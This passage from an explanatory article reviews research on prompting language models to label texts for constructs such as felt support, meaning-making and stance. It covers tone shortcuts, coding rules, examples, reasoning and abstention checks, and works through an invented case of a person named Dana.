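Labelled examples in the prompt had more influence than definitions. In another test, the researchers swapped two definitions in each codebook and gave the model examples similar to the text it had to label. On political violence, Mistral scored 0.37 by the new definitions when the examples kept their old labels, and 0.74 when the examples matched the new definitions. But a simple program that copied the most common label among the nearest examples achieved 74–93% of the gain from examples on party platforms and violence. A model can therefore do better with examples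 without learning the definition. If every example of felt support were a warm chat, the model might learn to treat a warm tone as felt support.

### What a good score leaves open

In a companion paper, *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) point out that a model can match the human labels without applying the written rules. The tone-only model did this for 160 of the 200 conversations in the invented collection.

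A low score is just as ambiguous, because the codebook may leave out something the original coders knew. Tai and Li give the example of a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for European summits. The original coders, who had trained together, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, while other coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

Tai and Li read five to ten disagreements of each common type before changing anything. They decide whether the model broke a clear rule, the rule was unclear, the reference label was wrong, or no rule covered the case. They rewrite only the unclear rules and test the new version on other texts. This reduced the targeted errors in both codebooks they tried. They also replace the label names with codes such as "L001" to find out how much a model depends on the names. A researcher could do the same with "felt support",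 keeping the definition but removing the word that suggests kind messages.

### When a happy ending isn't enough

Positive meaning-making is reporting a positive change that resulted from a bad event, so its definition has to exclude improvements that the writer doesn't attribute to the event. A person who writes "That was a bad time in my life; things are much better now" mentions a bad event and a good outcome, but doesn't say that one led to the other. A model that relied on signs that a problem was resolved would count this as positive meaning-making anyway.

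Suppose Dana writes about her lost presentation a year later. The coding rules would treat these invented remarks differently:

| Dana's remark | Meaning-making? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We found the file and the talk went well." | No | The problem ended, but she reports no change that came from it |
| "I saw a counsellor afterwards and I'm calmer now." | No | The counselling helped her, not the bad evening |
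| "It taught me never to rely on anyone." | No | The lesson isn't a positive one |
| "That night taught me to say when I'm scared, and I'm glad it did." | Yes | The bad evening led to a change she values |

In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) tested how much such rules help. They had about 800 texts in which young women with a past mental health diagnosis reflected on their lives. Trained coders had labelled these for meaning-making. Nearly as many texts had labels for negative core beliefs, which are sweeping negative judgements about oneself, other people or the world. They also used 800 Reddit posts labelled for gratitude, a simpler construct.

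They wrote several versions of each definition, task description and background note, along with a list of rules, and combined these at random into 50 prompts per construct. They found the best and worst prompts on one set of texts, then compared them on another. They also tried adding four to ten labelled examples. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Construct and model | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Best prompt with examples |
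|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude, GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gratitude, Llama 3.3 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Meaning-making, GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Meaning-making, Llama 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Negative core beliefs, GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Negative core beliefs, Llama 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The gap between the worst and best prompts exaggerates what most researchers would gain from a better prompt, because few would write the worst of 50. The best prompt was clearly better than the median one only for gratitude. For meaning-making with GPT-5.4, it brought no real improvement over the median.

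Two of the rules address happy endings. One required the bad event to have caused the good outcome, and the other specified that doing better now is not enough. With either rule in the prompt, GPT-5.4's precision was 3 percentage points higher on average, and its recall fell by at most one point. A written rule against relying on happy endings may therefore help a little. But the researchers measured this on the same texts they used to choose the prompts, and they didn't report how many errors involved happy endings.

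Most rules made the model stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling cases apart. Of the 71 prompt components that Anglin and colleagues examined, only three improved both precision and recall, and only by a point.

In the final test, GPT-5.4 found 94% of the texts with meaning-making, but the coders disagreed with 23% of its "yes" answers. The researchers read some of the disagreements and found that the model often counted a brief remark, such as "shown me that I can get through anything", in a text mostly about harm, while the coders wanted a more substantial change. This differs from the happy-ending mistake because the writer does credit the bad event with the benefit.

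The gratitude results suggest that choosing prompts by their scores can select for the shortcut if the reference labels partly follow tone. The coders sometimes labelled posts as grateful that were merely cheerful, such as birthday wishes, while GPT-5.4 did not. The best-scoring prompt told the model to "Pay particular attention to positive words", and the worst warned it that some positive posts are happy but not grateful. Neither instruction changed the average F1 by more than a point, so it may be chance that they appeared in the best and worst prompts.

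### Guidelines for judging a therapy session

In *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) had models answer twelve questions about the relationship between counsellor and client, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three trained raters had already scored the same 79 sessions.

Some prompts contained only the questions. Others added general guidelines, which used the same wording for every question, from substantial evidence against the statement to substantial evidence for it. The detailed guidelines described each score separately for each question, including which behaviours to look for and how often they should occur. Raters and models were told to start from a neutral 3 rather than assume the relationship was good, a sensible precaution when most clients are polite.

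The paper reports that replacing general guidelines with detailed ones raised the average correlation with the human raters by 23.61%, but the overall correlations for the three models compared imply a smaller rise of about 16%, from 0.41 to 0.47. Asking the models to cite evidence before scoring raised the correlations by another 0.01 to 0.02, and GPT-4 achieved the highest, 0.50. The gain from detailed guidelines was much larger for some questions, such as whether the client and counsellor liked each other, where GPT-4's correlation rose by 76%.

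The three raters had also helped write the guidelines, so some of the gain may come from models learning the raters' conventions. Because the raters were observers, matching their ratings more closely may not mean matching clients' ratings more closely, as shown by the client who fell asleep, thanked the counsellor and rated the bond at 1.25.

*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom et al., 2026), a review of LLM judges in health care, describes a larger improvement on a more factual task. A model graded answers to medical questions from 0 to 3, and its average error fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when researchers added examples to the prompt, then to 0.62 when they added guidelines. In another study in the review, five models matched clinicians' labels, on average, 99% of the time for grammar but only 49% for empathy. It may simply be harder to write good guidelines for empathy.

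### Training on rewritten texts

Warning a model about misleading tone seems to do little. In the study that linked stance errors to sentiment, Li and colleagues told the model in the prompt that a text's sentiment may differ from the author's attitude and that it shouldn't base its answer on emotion alone.

They compared this with a trained correction. A language model first gives its answer and its reasons. A second, much smaller model then reads the text, the answer and the reasons, and decides on the final stance. The researchers trained this second model on ordinary labelled texts and on two kinds of rewrite:

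- One rewrite changed the wording and emotion but kept the stance, so the correct label stayed the same.
- The other changed as little as possible while reversing the stance, so the correct label changed too.

The first kind trains the small model not to change its answer just because the tone changes, and the second trains it to respond to words that should change the answer. The table shows the researchers' measure of bias, where lower is better.

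| Collection and model | Plain prompt | Prompt with warning | Trained correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad's tweets, GPT-3.5 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 11.3 |
| Mohammad's tweets, Llama 2 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| P-Stance, GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 23.5 | 16.0 |
| P-Stance, Llama 2 | 23.4 | 24.9 | 17.2 |
| VAST, GPT-3.5 | 28.7 | 30.5 | 13.3 |
| VAST, Llama 2 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 19.9 |

The warning made the bias worse in four of the six cases. The correction reduced it in five. The exception was Llama 2 on VAST, if its starting bias is taken as 16.9, the average of the paper's separate figures for each tone. The paper elsewhere gives 23.9, which would mean the correction reduced the bias there too.

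The correction started from answers to a prompt with four worked examples, and some of the improvement came from those examples. On Mohammad's tweets, the examples alone lowered GPT-3.5's bias from 27.1 to 18.1, but they raised Llama 2's from 17.8 to 27.5. The bias measure also isn't specific to tone, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that tone has less influence.

The rewrites seem to have helped. When the researchers left out those that changed only the emotion and wording, the bias for GPT-3.5 on VAST doubled to 26.5. The rewrites mattered even more for topics the small model hadn't seen in training. For such topics in Mohammad's tweets, the corrected answers scored 72.5 out of 100 with the rewrites and 61.4 without them. GPT-3.5 with worked examples and no correction scored 71.5.

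This method would be harder to use for felt support. An author can oppose a policy cheerfully or angrily, so a rewrite can change the tone without changing the label. But if someone rewrote the messages from Dana's friends in a colder tone, Dana might have felt less supported, and nobody could ask her. Training a model to give the same answer to both versions would also teach it to ignore tone completely, even though tone is fair evidence of felt support.

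### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning might keep a model from treating friendly messages as decisive, but most direct tests of it concern sentiment itself. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) had models classify film reviews as positive or negative, product reviews on a five-point scale, and Reddit comments by 27 emotions. For the seven models that could answer with or without a reasoning stage, the table shows how many points reasoning added to their F1 scores (out of 100) on average.

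| Task | No examples in the prompt | Best number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Product reviews, 5 labels | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Emotions, 27 labels | +4.3 | +3.4 |

Huang and Wang conclude that reasoning often harms simple sentiment classification, as earlier work on financial texts had found. The largest drop they report, 19.9 points on film reviews, comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. The two models also differ in other ways, and the gap vanished when the prompt included examples. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model better isolates its effect, and doing so made almost no difference on film reviews.

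When reasoning caused errors, models often focused on a minor flaw in a clearly positive review, such as a weak subplot, and sometimes changed the verdict because of it. That is a mistake when judging overall tone. But a small detail that conflicts with the tone, like Dana's two unanswered hints, may be the best evidence in the text of whether someone felt supported. Reasoning could therefore make a model worse at classifying sentiment but better at avoiding sentiment shortcuts, or the reverse.

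The prompt experiments by Anglin and colleagues are closer to the problem, and their results are mixed. Asking GPT-5.4 to say what it noticed before answering raised its score for negative core beliefs from 0.83 to 0.89 with the best prompt, but slightly lowered its scores for meaning-making and gratitude. With the worst prompt and worked examples, the same instruction cut the score for core beliefs from 0.81 to 0.45. In a small test on 70 texts, GPT-5.4 scored 0.89 with its built-in reasoning off and 0.86 at the medium setting, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

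Training models to write better reasons is no safer as a remedy. In the visual persuasion study, it mostly reduced the shortcuts that models stated in their reasons, but it also made the evidence they cited less predictive of their answers.

### Checking before scoring

None of these methods helps if the text doesn't contain the evidence. Ding and colleagues propose a separate check after a model has gathered its evidence and before it gives a score. The model would have to establish who acted, towards whom and when, and whether the text includes the person's own view of what happened. If the question is about a cause, such as whether social media disturbed someone's sleep, the text would also have to support that link. If any of this is missing, the model would decline to answer, mark the question as unresolved, or ask for the information.

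In Dana's case, the first parts are easy because her friends wrote to her on the evening in question. But Dana doesn't say in the chat how she felt about their messages, so the model should report that they offered help and that it can't tell whether she felt supported. If she had written "I kept hinting that I was scared and nobody asked", the model could answer no based on her own view.

Ding and colleagues haven't tested the check. It would clearly address some of the mistakes in their traces, such as counting friends' disclosures as the participant's own. It may do less to prevent mistakes about friendly messages, because the model that predicted 3.8 for support had already labeled those messages direct evidence. A model that confuses kindness with feeling supported could repeat the mistake during the check and approve its own answer.

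Declining to answer also has a drawback. Suppose that 60 of the 200 invented conversations include the person's own view and that a model judges 57 of those correctly. If it judges the other 140 by tone and gets 80% of them right, it is correct on 169 of the 200, or 84.5%. If it declines those 140, it is right on 95% of the conversations it answers but gives no judgment for most people. A counsellor deciding whom to check on might prefer that, but a researcher estimating how many people felt supported might not. Leaving out the 140 could also bias the researcher's estimate, because people who write about their feelings may differ from those who don't. For those 140, the model could instead give a rough probability, marked as based on tone alone.

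Testing the check would require pairs of chats that differ only in whether the person says how they felt. To pass, a model should answer when the person says so and decline when they don't, however warm the other messages are. Researchers would also have to count refusals as results.
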